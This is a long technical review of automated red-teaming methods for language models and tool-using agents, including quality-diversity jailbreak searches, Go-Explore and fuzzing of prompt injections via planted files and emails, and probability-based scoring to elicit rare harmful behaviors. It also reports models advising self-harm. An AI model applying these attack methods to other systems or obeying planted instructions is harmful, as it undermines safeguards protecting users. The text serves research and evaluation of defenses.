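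Rainbow Teaming repeated the first comparison on a harmless task, finding trivia questions that the target answers incorrectly. Writing every question from scratch filled 90% of the cells with an average score of 0.79, while the full method filled 97% with an average score of 0.91. For this task, a question that failed to fool the target could still enter an empty cell so that later questions could build on it.

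*T-MAP* (2026) provides a second test, on a GPT-5-mini agent that uses tools such as email, a web browser and a file system. The grid had 64 cells, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful task. The four methods in the table differ in whether they reuse prompts from other cells and whether they learn from what happened when the agent used its tools. Each method had 300 tries in each of five environments.

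| Method | Reuses other cells' prompts | Learns from tool use | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tries | No | No | 10.0% |
| Refining prompts within a cell | No | Yes | 15.6% |
| Moving prompts between cells | Yes | No | 32.5% |
| Full method | Yes | Yes | 57.8% |

On average, moving prompts between cells helped more than learning from tool use within one cell. In the email and browser environments, however, refining prompts within a cell did slightly better, though the difference in each was only three prompts out of 64 and may be due to chance. In both environments, the moved prompts were refused less often but led to fewer completed attacks. Moving a prompt may carry over the wording that gets past a refusal but not knowledge of how a particular tool works.

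*T-MAP* also shows that this kind of search can start without any successes. With one prompt per cell and no further search, the success rate was zero in three of the five environments, yet the full method reached between 47% and 64% in all three. The search could still build on intermediate results, because the judge placed each attempt on one of four levels: refused, failed with an error, partly completed or fully completed. Getting past a refusal also wasn't very rare. In the code environment, GPT-5-mini refused all 64 one-off prompts, but independent tries eventually got past a refusal in about a quarter of the cells.

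None of these experiments tests whether stepping stones help find a behavior so rare that no cell contains even a partial success. In that case, moving prompts between cells would only spread prompts that don't work.

### What the grid can't tell apart

Whoever designs the grid decides in advance which failures count as different. If two fraud prompts in the same style exploit different weaknesses in the target, they still compete for one cell, and the search keeps only one. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold many prompts. On one target, its archive grew to about 10,400 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming, which stores only one per cell. Storing more prompts per cell preserves more variety but doesn't change the categories, and Dang and colleagues list the need to define these by hand as a limitation.

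The opposite problem occurs when one weakness fills many cells. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the check for similar wording in step 4, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts' overlap in wording also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search was putting nearly the same prompt in many cells. A full grid of 100 successes may therefore represent far fewer than 100 weaknesses.

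Some failures fit no cell in the grid, such as the Russian answer a model gave to an English question about a lifeboat. No category covers answers in the wrong language, so the search would never direct the rewriting model toward one. If such an answer turned up by accident, nothing in the judge's instructions would favor keeping it, because they concern offensive language, incitement and help with crimes. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed categories are a limitation and suggest that future versions could discover categories automatically. A later section covers searches without preset categories, which are meant to avoid this problem.

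Even within its categories, the grid provides little information about specific behaviors. A cell for cybercrime counts as a success if the target says anything harmful about cybercrime. In a harder test, Samvelyan and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 specific behaviors from a public benchmark and sampled four responses to each from the target. The benchmark's classifier counted eight successes covering seven behaviors, while Llama Guard counted 66 covering 41. Both success rates are far below those for broad categories.

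### Sorting prompts after writing them

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, kept a grid of harm types and attack styles but had classifiers sort each prompt after the target had responded. They also trained several attacker models, each specializing in some of the styles, instead of rewriting stored prompts. The reward for a prompt x aimed at harm type c and style s is the average, over the target's responses y, of

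p(c | x, y) × p(s | x) × r(x, y)

The first two terms are the classifiers' estimates of how likely the prompt and response are to belong to the intended type of harm, and how likely the prompt is to have the intended style. The third is the harm score. If these are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the reward is their product, 0.36. An attacker therefore gets little reward for a harmful prompt of the wrong kind. The archive supplies earlier prompts for training, so successful examples of each kind stay available.

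On three target models, the prompts from this method filled 97% to 99% of the grid. The best competing method, Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet training, filled 75% to 81%. The total harm score over all cells was also 14% to 33% higher than the GFlowNet's, mostly because more cells were filled. Dividing each total by the share of cells filled gives an average score per filled cell that was slightly lower than the GFlowNet's on two targets and about 8% higher on the third.

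Wang and colleagues measured success with the same categories they had trained on, which favors their method. The attackers' training data also included prompts that an existing jailbreaking method had improved, which gave them some examples of what works. Without such examples, the multiplication could be a problem, because if every response gets a harm score of zero, the reward is zero in every cell, however well a prompt matches its intended category.

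### Grouping prompts without a grid

Instead of preset categories, Shelar and Desell used groups of similar prompts, which they call species, that form during the search. This still requires a definition of similarity, and they compared two. One uses the distance between the prompts' embeddings. The other uses a language model that estimates whether one text implies another, and treats two prompts as similar only if each seems to imply the other.

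They also compared two ways of grouping prompts. In the first, a prompt joins a group if it is close enough to the group's best member. In the second, it only needs to be close to some other members, so a group can grow in small steps until its most distant prompts have little in common.

The chained groups depended heavily on the similarity measure. On a test set of 3,139 prompts, embeddings produced 167 groups, and only 1.7% of their members were off topic. The implication measure produced ten groups, one of which held 96% of all the grouped prompts, and about 81% of the members were off topic.

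Shelar and Desell then ran each version ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run, and looked at the harm scores of the best 50 prompts.

| Similarity measure | How groups form | Groups at the end | Typical score of best 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Closeness to best member | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Closeness to best member | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chains | 2 | 0.80 |
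| No groups | | | 0.60 |

One version ended with only two groups but still tied for the highest score, so the number of groups is a poor guide to how well the search is doing. Scores also varied a lot between runs. The uncertainty ranges for the differences between the two ways of forming groups include zero, so chaining may not be better.

The versions differed more clearly in what they found. With chains and embeddings, the groups whose best prompts scored above 0.9 covered 20 topics. With chains and the implication measure, 70 ungrouped prompts scored that high, but they covered only seven topics, and nearly half of the prompts traced back to a single starting prompt. Without a grid, the similarity measure influences the results much as the list of categories did before.

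### When both responses are safe

In Rainbow Teaming, the judge compares the target's responses to determine which prompts to keep. This works well when only one response is harmful. It is much less clear what happens when the target refuses both prompts, as it normally does at the start of a search for a rare failure.

The judge's instructions don't allow a tie, so it has to pick one of the two responses as more harmful. The instructions list features that make a response less harmful, such as refusing, explaining why the request is wrong or suggesting something better to do. The judge should therefore pick a curt refusal over one with an explanation. But a curt refusal isn't necessarily closer to a dangerous answer, and may even come from a target that is more likely to refuse. If so, the comparison is a deceptive reward, and the search would fill its grid with prompts that produce curt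 refusals.

If the judge's choices between refusals are essentially random, the stored prompts will change without getting better or worse. The search can still recognize and keep a real success, so it does no worse than random sampling that saves its successes. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, a run of 32,000 to 64,000 prompts would have a 27% to 47% chance of finding at least one.

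The published checks don't establish how well the judge handles such pairs. They compared human labels with GPT-4's and Llama Guard's judgments of whether single responses were harmful, but the judge that guided the search was Llama 2 70B, which ranked pairs.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared their judge with a simpler rule that keeps whichever prompt gets the higher Llama Guard score. The simpler rule produced more successes as measured by Llama Guard but fewer as measured by GPT-4, which suggests that the search was exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes. The Llama Guard scores also soon reached their maximum of 1, after which the archive hardly changed. The pairwise judge kept finding improvements because it could still identify the worse of two harmful responses. However, this advantage comes at the end of a search, when most cells already contain a success.

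*RainbowPlus* went back to scores anyway because each cell holds many prompts, and scoring each prompt once with a classifier takes much less computing than comparing every new prompt with all the old ones. Dang and colleagues reported success rates of up to 97% for the best prompt in each cell. Their own runs of Rainbow Teaming on the same four targets reached only 3% to 64%, far below the rates in the original paper. Those runs used newer targets, half as many iterations and a rewriting model with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, so the original method may have been at a disadvantage. The scorer and the final evaluator were also two versions of Llama Guard, so they may share some mistakes.

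A new prompt enters the archive only if it scores above 0.6, so the archive collects no near misses. Against a target that nearly always refuses, the search would have little to build on except the prompts it started with. This may partly explain why *RainbowPlus* averaged 81% over 12 targets in a separate benchmark but reached only 6% on GPT-4.1 Nano, where a competing method reached 20.5%. Dang and colleagues suggest instead that their method did worse because it lacks the warm-up phase in which its competitor learns from earlier attempts.

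In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) describes a search that had nothing to guide it on one target. The method combines preset attack strategies instead of rewriting whole prompts. Its grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six text encodings and six prompt lengths. A simple check for refusal phrases scored each response 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous response, and 0.8 or 1 for compliance.

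The search filled only 36 of the 216 cells. It reached scores of 0.8 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with different strategies working on each. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every stored prompt scored 0.4. A new prompt needed a higher score to replace an old one, so the first prompt in each cell stayed there for the rest of the run. Mitra concludes that the search had no improvements in score to follow because Claude tended to redirect the conversation without clearly refusing.

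The scoring may be equally at fault, because it put all ambiguous responses in a single band. A more detailed judge might have found that some came closer to compliance than others. Mitra used at most 900 prompts per target and doesn't claim that a larger search would fail. Every prompt also contained the same vague request for help with something harmful, so even a response that counted as compliance might have contained nothing dangerous.

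## Go-Explore against a tool-using agent

A chatbot's refusal provides little information to guide a search, but an agent that uses tools also leaves a record of its actions. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) used this record in *Large Empirical Case Study* to adapt Go-Explore, which returns to stored states and explores from them. Their target was an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Go-Explore had already found simulated car crashes without a score for near misses. Near misses were also hard to score here because the agent refused most dangerous requests.

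The paper concluded that shaping, which gives extra rewards for promising behavior, always made the search worse. If true, this would be a serious concern for anyone writing a shaping heuristic, but the evidence is only a handful of runs.

### The simulated tools and the archive

The agent could use simulated files, email, web pages, network requests and a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Some of the files contained planted instructions, and the agent failed if it followed them. The searcher varied the user's messages to the agent but did not change the planted text.

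A state is the conversation so far and the agent's tool calls. Chains of states could be up to six steps long, and most runs lasted 90 seconds.

Bhatt and colleagues compared two ways to decide whether a state is new. The *tools-only* definition uses the names of the tools the agent called. The *full-intent* definition also uses the details of each call, the tools' outputs and the last three messages.

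### When every refusal looks the same

An agent that refuses a request usually calls no tools, so under the tools-only definition, refusing to delete a file looks the same as refusing to run a command. Bhatt and colleagues report that 96% of the attempted intents fell into a single cell for this reason, so the archive could barely distinguish them.

The full-intent definition separates these attempts by what the user asked rather than how the agent reacted. It also turns the text into a hash, a short code that changes with any edit, so two refused requests that differ by one word get separate cells. The first definition is too coarse for a search that needs near misses, while the full-intent definition is too fine. Neither records whether one refusal came closer to compliance than another.

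Putting all refusals in one cell keeps dead ends out of the archive, so the search spends more time in states where the agent has already done something. It loses useful information only if some refusals are better starting points than others, which the experiments didn't test.

### Findings and verified attacks

The judge in these experiments was a set of rules with two levels. A *finding* is any episode that triggers a rule for suspicious behavior. A *verified attack* must also meet three conditions:

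1. An untrusted source, such as a file or an email, returned text containing injected instructions.
2. The agent carried out a dangerous operation immediately afterwards.
3. The operation succeeded.

Bhatt and colleagues report that 70% to 90% of findings were false positives. They list the numbers of findings and verified attacks for 18 runs. Across these runs, 17 of 123 findings were verified attacks, so 86% were false positives. (Their own total of 13 attacks leaves out two of the runs.) In the best run, six of ten findings were verified, but 13 of the 18 runs had no verified attacks.

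The low attack counts are partly due to the target's safety training. Tests on gpt-oss-20b, which has less safety training, found 132 to 144 attacks, but the study excludes these results.

A verified attack may not be real, because some of the searcher's messages directly asked for sensitive operations, such as deleting a file. If the agent read a planted file and then did what the message had asked, the episode could pass all three conditions even though the planted text had no effect. The second condition can also miss real attacks, because it excludes an agent that takes one harmless step before obeying the planted text. A more reliable check would repeat the episode several times with the planted text removed. If the agent carried out the operation just as often, the text was not the cause.

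### Five seeds and two state definitions

A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, so a later run can repeat them. Bhatt and colleagues ran each state definition with five seeds for 90 seconds and counted the findings.

| Seed | Tools-only | Full-intent |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

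The full-intent definition has the higher average only because of seed 42. Without that seed, both averages are exactly 1.75.

The eightfold spread that Bhatt and colleagues attribute to the seed comes from comparing the two definitions on the same seed, where one had 16 findings and the other 2. They are still right that results differ greatly between runs, and that a comparison based on one seed is unreliable.

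However, the seed may not be the main cause. In another experiment, three simple agents with the same seed ran for 60 seconds each and produced 7, 0 and 0 findings. The seed probably controls the searcher's choices but not GPT-4o-mini's responses, which also vary by chance. Each run had a time limit rather than a message limit, so slower responses would also mean fewer tries.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this kind of variation on a much larger scale, using 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of programming tasks. An agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Scores varied even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable next word.

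Several other conclusions in the Go-Explore study are based on single runs. For example, Bhatt and colleagues say that longer runs barely help, because runs of 20, 60 and 150 seconds produced 0, 0 and 1 findings. They also recommend the tools-only definition because it produced six verified attacks while more detailed definitions produced none. All six came from one 150-second run with an input filter on, while the full-intent run they compare it with lasted 90 seconds and had no filter.

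### Does reward shaping always harm the search?

The shaped reward gave a state 10 points for being new, 5 for each suspicious-behavior rule it triggered, 10 for reaching a secret and 20 for getting past the filter. A verified attack added another 100 points, and severity added more. The table shows the runs most relevant to the claim, all with seed 42.

| Setup | Shaping | Seconds | Tool calls | Findings | Verified attacks |
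|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-intent states | No | 90 | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| Full-intent states | Yes | 90 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Tools-only states | No | 90 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Shaping as the only change | Yes | 90 | 136 | 18 | 0 |
| Shaping, full-intent states and targeted prompts | Yes | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bhatt and colleagues count both comparisons against shaping, but they use a different measure each time. In the first, findings fell from 16 to 1 with shaping. In the second, findings rose from 2 to 18, which they call harmful because none of the 18 was a verified attack, although the run without shaping had no verified attacks either. Shaping hurt once and helped once when measured by findings, and made no difference in either comparison when measured by verified attacks.

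The drop from 16 findings to 1 is also weak evidence on its own. The 16 is the outlier from the seed test, where the other four full-intent runs had 0, 1, 2 and 4 findings without any shaping, so a single finding is within their range. The shaped run also made only 7 tool calls instead of 84, and its rate of findings per call was only slightly lower (0.14 instead of 0.19). Bhatt and colleagues say that the rewards made the search settle too early on a few states, but some runs without shaping were just as inactive, including one that lasted three minutes and made no tool calls.

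It is also unclear how the bonus could have caused the fall. The first comparison tested a bonus for attacks with a proven cause, but neither run produced a verified attack. The bonus was therefore never awarded, unless unverified findings could also receive the severity points.

The paper's abstract page makes the result sound much more general than it is. Bhatt and colleagues write there that shaping caused exploration to collapse "in 94% of runs", but the 94% is the drop in findings between two runs, from 16 to 1.

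One result may even favor shaping. A 180-second run described as using "full optimization" had 26 findings and five verified attacks, while a simple agent given the same time had none. If full optimization includes the shaped reward, as the name suggests, then the same combination that found nothing in 90 seconds produced the second-most verified attacks among the 18 runs with both counts.

The study still gives a plausible example of how shaping can mislead. Each triggered rule earned points, and most triggered rules were false alarms, so the search was rewarded for finding the judge's mistakes. That could explain a run with 18 findings and no verified attacks, but it could also be bad luck. If each finding had an independent 14% chance of being verified, the average over the 18 runs, a run with 18 findings would have no verified attacks about 7% of the time.

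A search that scores partial progress can also succeed, as the one in *T-MAP* did. Its judge graded how far the agent got in each attempt, and on a sample of 96 attempts, these grades correlated with human annotators' grades at 0.83. The experiments didn't include a version without the intermediate grades, so they don't show how much those grades helped. But because the grades describe what the agent did, they are less likely to mislead than points for triggering an unreliable rule.

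### What a sound test of shaping would need

The five full-intent runs allow a rough estimate of how many runs a proper comparison would take. Their average is 4.6 findings, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. The usual formula for comparing two averages is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

where n is the number of runs of each version, s is the standard deviation and d is the difference to detect. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If shaping halved the number of findings, d would be 2.3 and n would be about 125.

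This is only approximate, since five runs are too few to measure the spread well and the counts are far from a bell curve. It is similar to the numbers in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which tested AI coding agents on a single task. That study estimated that detecting a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, and that telling different agents apart would take between 39 and 113. Such a test would be practical here, because 250 runs of 90 seconds take just over six hours even if run one after another.

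More runs wouldn't fix the measure, though. In a sound test, researchers would decide in advance to count verified attacks, and would remove the planted text to check whether it caused them. Verified attacks are rarer than findings, so the test might need longer runs or an easier target. Researchers would also give every run the same number of messages, since slow responses can affect the result under a time limit.

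The parts of the reward also need separate tests, because an evaluator who switches them all on together can't tell which to avoid. Points for new states encourage exploration, points for triggered rules depend on the judge, and points for a verified attack add nothing until the search has succeeded. Only the points for intermediate steps, such as reaching a secret, are reward shaping in the usual sense.

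### More agents, more attacks, the same four types

Bhatt and colleagues also ran groups of up to 100 agents with different seeds, giving each agent 60 seconds. Without the input filter, the number of attack types reached four at about 20 agents and stayed there, but the number of attacks kept growing, from 10 to 54 by 100 agents. They conclude that 20 agents are enough to discover the attack types and that more agents will mostly find the same types again.

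The count may have stopped at four because the categories are broad, rather than because the agent has no other weaknesses. The categories are things like writing a file or reading a secret, and there are only a few because the agent has only a few kinds of tool. With finer categories, the count might have kept rising.

A plateau is also weak evidence that no rare types remain to be found. If each agent had a 1% chance of finding a fifth type, a group of 100 would still miss it 37% of the time.

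With the filter on, the agents found only one type of attack. At 50 agents, they found 27 attacks with the filter and 10 without it. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the filter concentrates the search on the one type that still works. But adding more agents did not raise the count with the filter, while the count without it rose to 54 at 100 agents.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, base their method on the difference between attacks and types of attack. They argue that a search rewarded only for success keeps reusing a few techniques. In an earlier method, for instance, two of seven strategies supplied about 80% of the examples given to the attacker. Their search tries each entry in a published list of 132 ways to construct an injection, then reworks the failures using a judge's feedback. Against Qwen3.6-35B, it found successful attacks for more than 90% of the 34 broader techniques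 on the list, while none of the methods they compared it with exceeded 65%. The comparison favors their search because it measures coverage with the same list that guided the search. Like Rainbow Teaming's grid, the list also limits the search to differences that someone has already written down.

### Better records of what the agent did

Other recent searches also treat an agent's actions as states, with more careful tests. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a software-testing method called greybox fuzzing, which keeps an input if it makes a program behave in a new way. The search keeps an injection prompt if the agent responds with a new sequence of tool calls. It makes more variations of a prompt that triggered a new tool, a new step from one tool to another, or a new sequence as a whole.

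This state definition falls between the two in the Go-Explore study because it includes the details of each tool call but not the messages. Zhang and colleagues tested its value on an agent built on GPT-4.1, with 97 user tasks and up to 100 agent runs for each. A program written for each planted task checked whether the agent had completed it.

| Planted tasks completed at least once | With tool-call feedback | Without it |
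|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 79.1% |
| Medium | 30.1% | 20.2% |
| Hard | 43.3% | 21.6% |
| All | 70.7% | 59.6% |

The feedback helped most on the hard tasks, which usually take more steps. An archive should be most useful on these tasks, because the search can build on a prompt that gets the agent partway. This result is much better evidence for using simple, action-based states than a single Go-Explore run with six attacks. But the feedback can't help if the agent ignores every planted instruction, because its tool calls then look like those of an ordinary task.

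Newer models may come close to this. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested VeriGrey and another fuzzer against agents built on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and at most 0.7% of attempts succeeded. Both fuzzers had worked well on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results from GPT-4o-mini may therefore be a poor guide to how such searches perform on current agents.

ASPIRE itself succeeded in about half of its tests in one of the two benchmark environments. It keeps a graph of the routes by which planted text might affect an agent, from where the agent reads the text, through the agent's planning, to a harmful action. After each test, it marks the links along the route according to what happened, for example as supported or blocked, so even a failed test adds information about where it stopped. The graph distinguishes an attempt that failed because the agent never read the planted text from one that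 failed just before the final action, which a list of tool names might not do. ASPIRE counts a success only if fixed rules confirm the harmful effect and the record of the agent's actions links that effect to the planted text.

The search uses two language-model experts, one that looks for new weaknesses and one that follows up promising results. He and colleagues tested each expert alone, counting a weakness as distinct if it had a new combination of consequence, method and location.

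| Version | Successful tests | Distinct weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The follow-up expert had a slightly higher success rate than the explorer but found fewer than a third as many weaknesses. Without the graph, the success rate fell to zero. This may reflect the system's design more than the graph's quality, since both experts use the graph to propose tests.

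ASPIRE could choose its own harmful goals and write the user's requests, while the fuzzers had to work with fixed user tasks. Some of ASPIRE's advantage over the fuzzers may therefore come from choosing easier targets.

More detailed records also don't guarantee that a search has a signal to follow. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the Go-Explore study, reports a MAP-Elites search with 625 cells on chat models. The search sent 15,000 prompts to each model, and the responses were scored for harm from 0 to 1. On Llama-3-8B, 370 cells contained a response that scored above 0.5. On GPT-5-Mini, the search filled 72% of the grid, more than on any other model compared, but no response scored above 0.5.

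Munshi and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5-Mini is robust. But all four methods they tried on it, including random prompts, reached a maximum of exactly 0.50. This could also happen if the judges gave every cautious answer the same middling score, much as Mitra's scoring gave 0.4 to every stored response from Claude. In that case, the search could keep finding new kinds of prompt with no way to identify which came closer to a failure.

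## Scoring prompts by how close they come to a rare behavior

When the judge gives every response the same score, as in the search on GPT-5-Mini, a searcher can't tell from the responses which prompts came closer to a failure, but can sometimes tell from the target's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, including ones it has never given, so two prompts that both get refusals may differ a hundredfold in how likely a dangerous answer was.

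Researchers at Transluce and several universities turned this difference into a score in 2025. Li and colleagues trained *investigator agents*, models that write prompts to elicit a specified behavior from a target model. Four months later, Transluce added the *propensity bound*, a score for behaviors that an evaluator can describe but almost never sees.

### The probability of an unseen response

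A program can find the probability of a particular response without having the target generate it. The program gives the target the prompt and the response together, reads off the probability of each word piece in the response given everything before it, and multiplies these probabilities.

Suppose a response has ten pieces and each has a probability of 10%. The whole response then has a probability of one in ten billion, whose natural logarithm is −23.0. If a different prompt raises one piece to 50%, the logarithm rises to −21.4. Calculating the logarithm reveals this improvement, which no practical number of samples would.

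Li and colleagues first used this score to elicit exact strings. Their investigator reads a wanted response y and writes a prompt x, and its score is log p(y|x), where p is the target's probability. Training has three stages:

1. **Imitation.** The target answers many ordinary prompts, and the investigator learns to work backward from each response to its prompt.
2. **Comparison.** The investigator writes several prompts for each wanted response, and training favors those with higher scores.
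3. **Repetition with a penalty.** The second stage runs again several times, with a lower score for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would probably have written.

Imitation produces prompts on the right subject but doesn't reliably elicit the response. The second stage often converges on prompts that ask the target to repeat the desired text, which works but reveals little about the target. The penalty in the third stage pushes the investigator toward other strategies, much as a novelty reward does. One was to open with a list of topics that leads naturally to the response.

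In a test on 4,096 strings, the best prompts from all the repetitions combined scored −0.53 on average, compared with −0.62 for the second stage alone and −0.84 for imitation. The average prompt scored lower than after the second stage because some of the new strategies worked less well.

Li and colleagues also tried 50 requests that Llama-3.1 8B should refuse. The target response was an opening sentence that agrees to the request. With 25 prompts per request, the success rate was 42% after imitation and 98% after the second stage. An agreeable opening doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, so this version still relies on a hand-written shaping heuristic. Li and colleagues added a judge to the reward to keep the investigator from exploiting that heuristic.

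### From exact words to a description

Evaluators usually know what kind of behavior worries them but not the exact words a model would use. Li and colleagues therefore have one model write a response that fits a written description of the behavior, and the investigator then looks for a prompt that elicits that response. In early experiments, training the investigator directly on the judge's score worked significantly worse.

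They tested the two-step method on Llama-3.1 8B with two sets of descriptions. One came from common misconceptions, such as the belief that red makes bulls angry. The other came from symptoms in a manual of mental disorders. The table shows how often the best of 25 prompts elicited the behavior.

| Behavior | Descriptions | Imitation only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a misconception | 3,600 | 81.7% | 85.2% |
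| Showing signs of a disorder | 3,804 | 75.5% | 80.7% |

These success rates are high, but imitation alone accounts for most of them. The behaviors were therefore not very rare, so the results provide little evidence of how well the score works for very rare ones.

Some of the successes are also questionable. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the target went along with it. Most readers would call that fiction rather than a false belief. The judge was the same model as the target, so it may have made some of the same errors it was checking for.

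### Deriving the propensity bound

Scoring a prompt by the probability of one particular harmful response can badly underestimate how likely the prompt is to produce any harmful response. Suppose a prompt could lead to 1,000 different harmful responses, each with a probability of one in ten million. The score for any one of them, the natural logarithm of its probability, is −16.1. But the chance of getting one of the 1,000 is one in 10,000, which gives a score of −9.2.

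The propensity bound estimates the larger figure. Transluce presented it in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, and Chowdhury (2025) announced it as a "variational lower bound" on the probability of a behavior. Such a bound never exceeds the true value, and how close it comes depends on a second distribution that the evaluator chooses.

Let h(y) be 1 if the response y shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The elicitation probability of a prompt x is the total probability of all the responses that show it:

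P(x) = Σ p(y|x) × h(y)

Now take a second distribution q, which produces the behavior more often. It could be a version of the target with instructions to misbehave. Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

P(x) = Σ q(y|x) × h(y) × p(y|x)/q(y|x)

The right-hand side is an average over responses sampled from q, with each success weighted by p/q. This identity is called importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) starts from it to estimate failure rates.

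Suppose first that every response from q shows the behavior, so h is always 1. The average of p/q then equals P(x) if q can produce every response that shows the behavior, and is smaller if q misses some. Taking logarithms gives

log P(x) ≥ log(average of p/q) ≥ average of (log p − log q)

The second step uses Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm's curve bends downward, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For example, if p/q is 1/100 for one response and 1/10,000 for another, the average is 0.00505 and its logarithm is −5.3, while the average of the two logarithms is −6.9.

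The term −log q accounts for the many ways of showing the behavior. If q is uniform over the 1,000 harmful responses above, log p is −16.1 for each and −log q adds 6.9, which gives the correct total of −9.2.

### Two prompts that both appear safe

The bound is exact when q produces the harmful responses in the same proportions as the target does:

q(y|x) = p(y|x) × h(y) / P(x)

The ratio p/q then equals P(x) for every response, so the average of the logarithms is exactly log P(x). The table compares two prompts under this ideal second distribution.

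| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of any success in 1,000 direct samples | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Score with ideal second distribution | −13.8 | −9.2 |

About 90% of the time, 2,000 direct samples would produce no success for either prompt, and the searcher would have no reason to prefer B. With the ideal second distribution, one response per prompt is enough to show that B is 100 times as likely to elicit the behavior.

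This score estimates how likely the dangerous answer itself is, so nobody has to decide what a near miss looks like, as they do with the distance score for the simulated car. With an ideal second distribution, a prompt scores higher only if it makes the behavior more likely, so the reward can't be deceptive.

### Partial scores and their weight

A real second distribution sometimes fails to show the behavior. The yes-or-no version can't handle this, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and a single failure would ruin the average. With a graded judge score S, the score for one response is instead

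w × S + log p − log q

where w is a weight. By the same steps, the average of this score is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average of e^(wS) over the target's own responses. As 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page on which the mathematics channel presents Transluce, puts it, the bound covers both "how often and how much" responses meet the description.

Choosing the weight w involves a trade-off. Suppose S runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for the full behavior, so that a refusal counts for e^(−w) as much as a full success. At w = 5, a refusal counts for 0.7% of a success, so refusals contribute far more to the average than a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 responses. At w = 20, a refusal counts for about two billionths of a success.

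But when the weight is large, failures of the second distribution lower the score a lot. Suppose w is 20, and q gives an ordinary refusal half the time and is ideal otherwise. If we subtract w so that a full success again adds nothing, prompts A and B score −16.2 and −13.9. The difference has halved, from 4.6 to 2.3, and random variation in how often q refuses can easily hide it.

### When the second distribution is far from ideal

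If every response from q shows the behavior, the bound falls short of log P(x) by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the ideal distribution. The bound can therefore rank two prompts in the wrong order if q is closer to the ideal distribution for one than for the other. Suppose the shortfall is 1 for prompt A and 6 for prompt B, and that A scores −14.8 and B scores −15.2. The searcher would prefer A, even though it is 100 times less likely to produce the behavior.

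Such errors can be larger for long responses. If the target's log-probability for each token is on average 0.05 lower than q's, the total difference over 200 tokens is 10.

On behaviors that Burzyński and colleagues chose because they were almost never seen, both direct training and the propensity bound mostly failed.

A low score is thus no evidence that a prompt is safe, but a high score is more informative because errors in q can only lower the average. If the average for a yes-or-no behavior is −9.2, the elicitation probability is at least one in 10,000. This guarantee applies to the true average, however, and an estimate from a few responses can be too high by chance. Since a searcher tries many prompts and keeps those with the best scores, some of the prompts kept will have scored well by luck. Drawing fresh samples from the target would be a sensible check when the predicted rate is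 high enough for the behavior to show up in them.

### What the searches turned up

Transluce used reinforcement learning to train its searchers against Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to 3Blue1Brown, the searchers found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts, and other worrying behaviors that nobody had known about. Qwen 2.5 14B, for instance, recommended that a user with writer's block cut off a finger. Schwettmann described another case in a talk, where a Qwen model advised a simulated user with depression and anxiety to injure themselves as a reminder that they were still alive.

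The requirement that prompts be realistic matters because without it, a searcher might tell the target to recommend self-harm, which would reveal little about how the target treats a person who asks for help.

These individual examples show that the models can respond this way, but not how often they do. That frequency depends on both the prompt's elicitation probability, for which the bound gives a minimum, and how often real users write anything similar. Schwettmann acknowledged that the searches don't measure the latter, and said Transluce was building simulated users to help estimate it.

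### Building a second distribution

Angell and colleagues note that sampling from the ideal second distribution is generally infeasible. To build it directly, an evaluator would need to know which responses show the behavior and how likely each one is, and the purpose of the search is to find this out.

Their substitute is the target itself, with its internal activity changed to make harmful responses more common. They also mix in some of the original target's probabilities, so that every response the target could give remains possible under the second distribution. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes an approach that changes the model's parameters instead. One training signal pushes the altered model toward the behavior, and another limits how far it departs from the original. According to the same paper, a finite sample may miss rare, large errors in the resulting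 estimates.

*BLOOM-WILT*, an auditing method from 2026, uses a second distribution to produce examples rather than to score prompts. Before each word piece, it computes the target's probabilities twice, once normally and once with instructions to show the behavior and a short opening phrase that discourages refusal. It then removes any piece that is too unlikely under the unmodified target and samples from a mixture of the two distributions. A second language model writes the user's messages and revises its strategy after each attempt.

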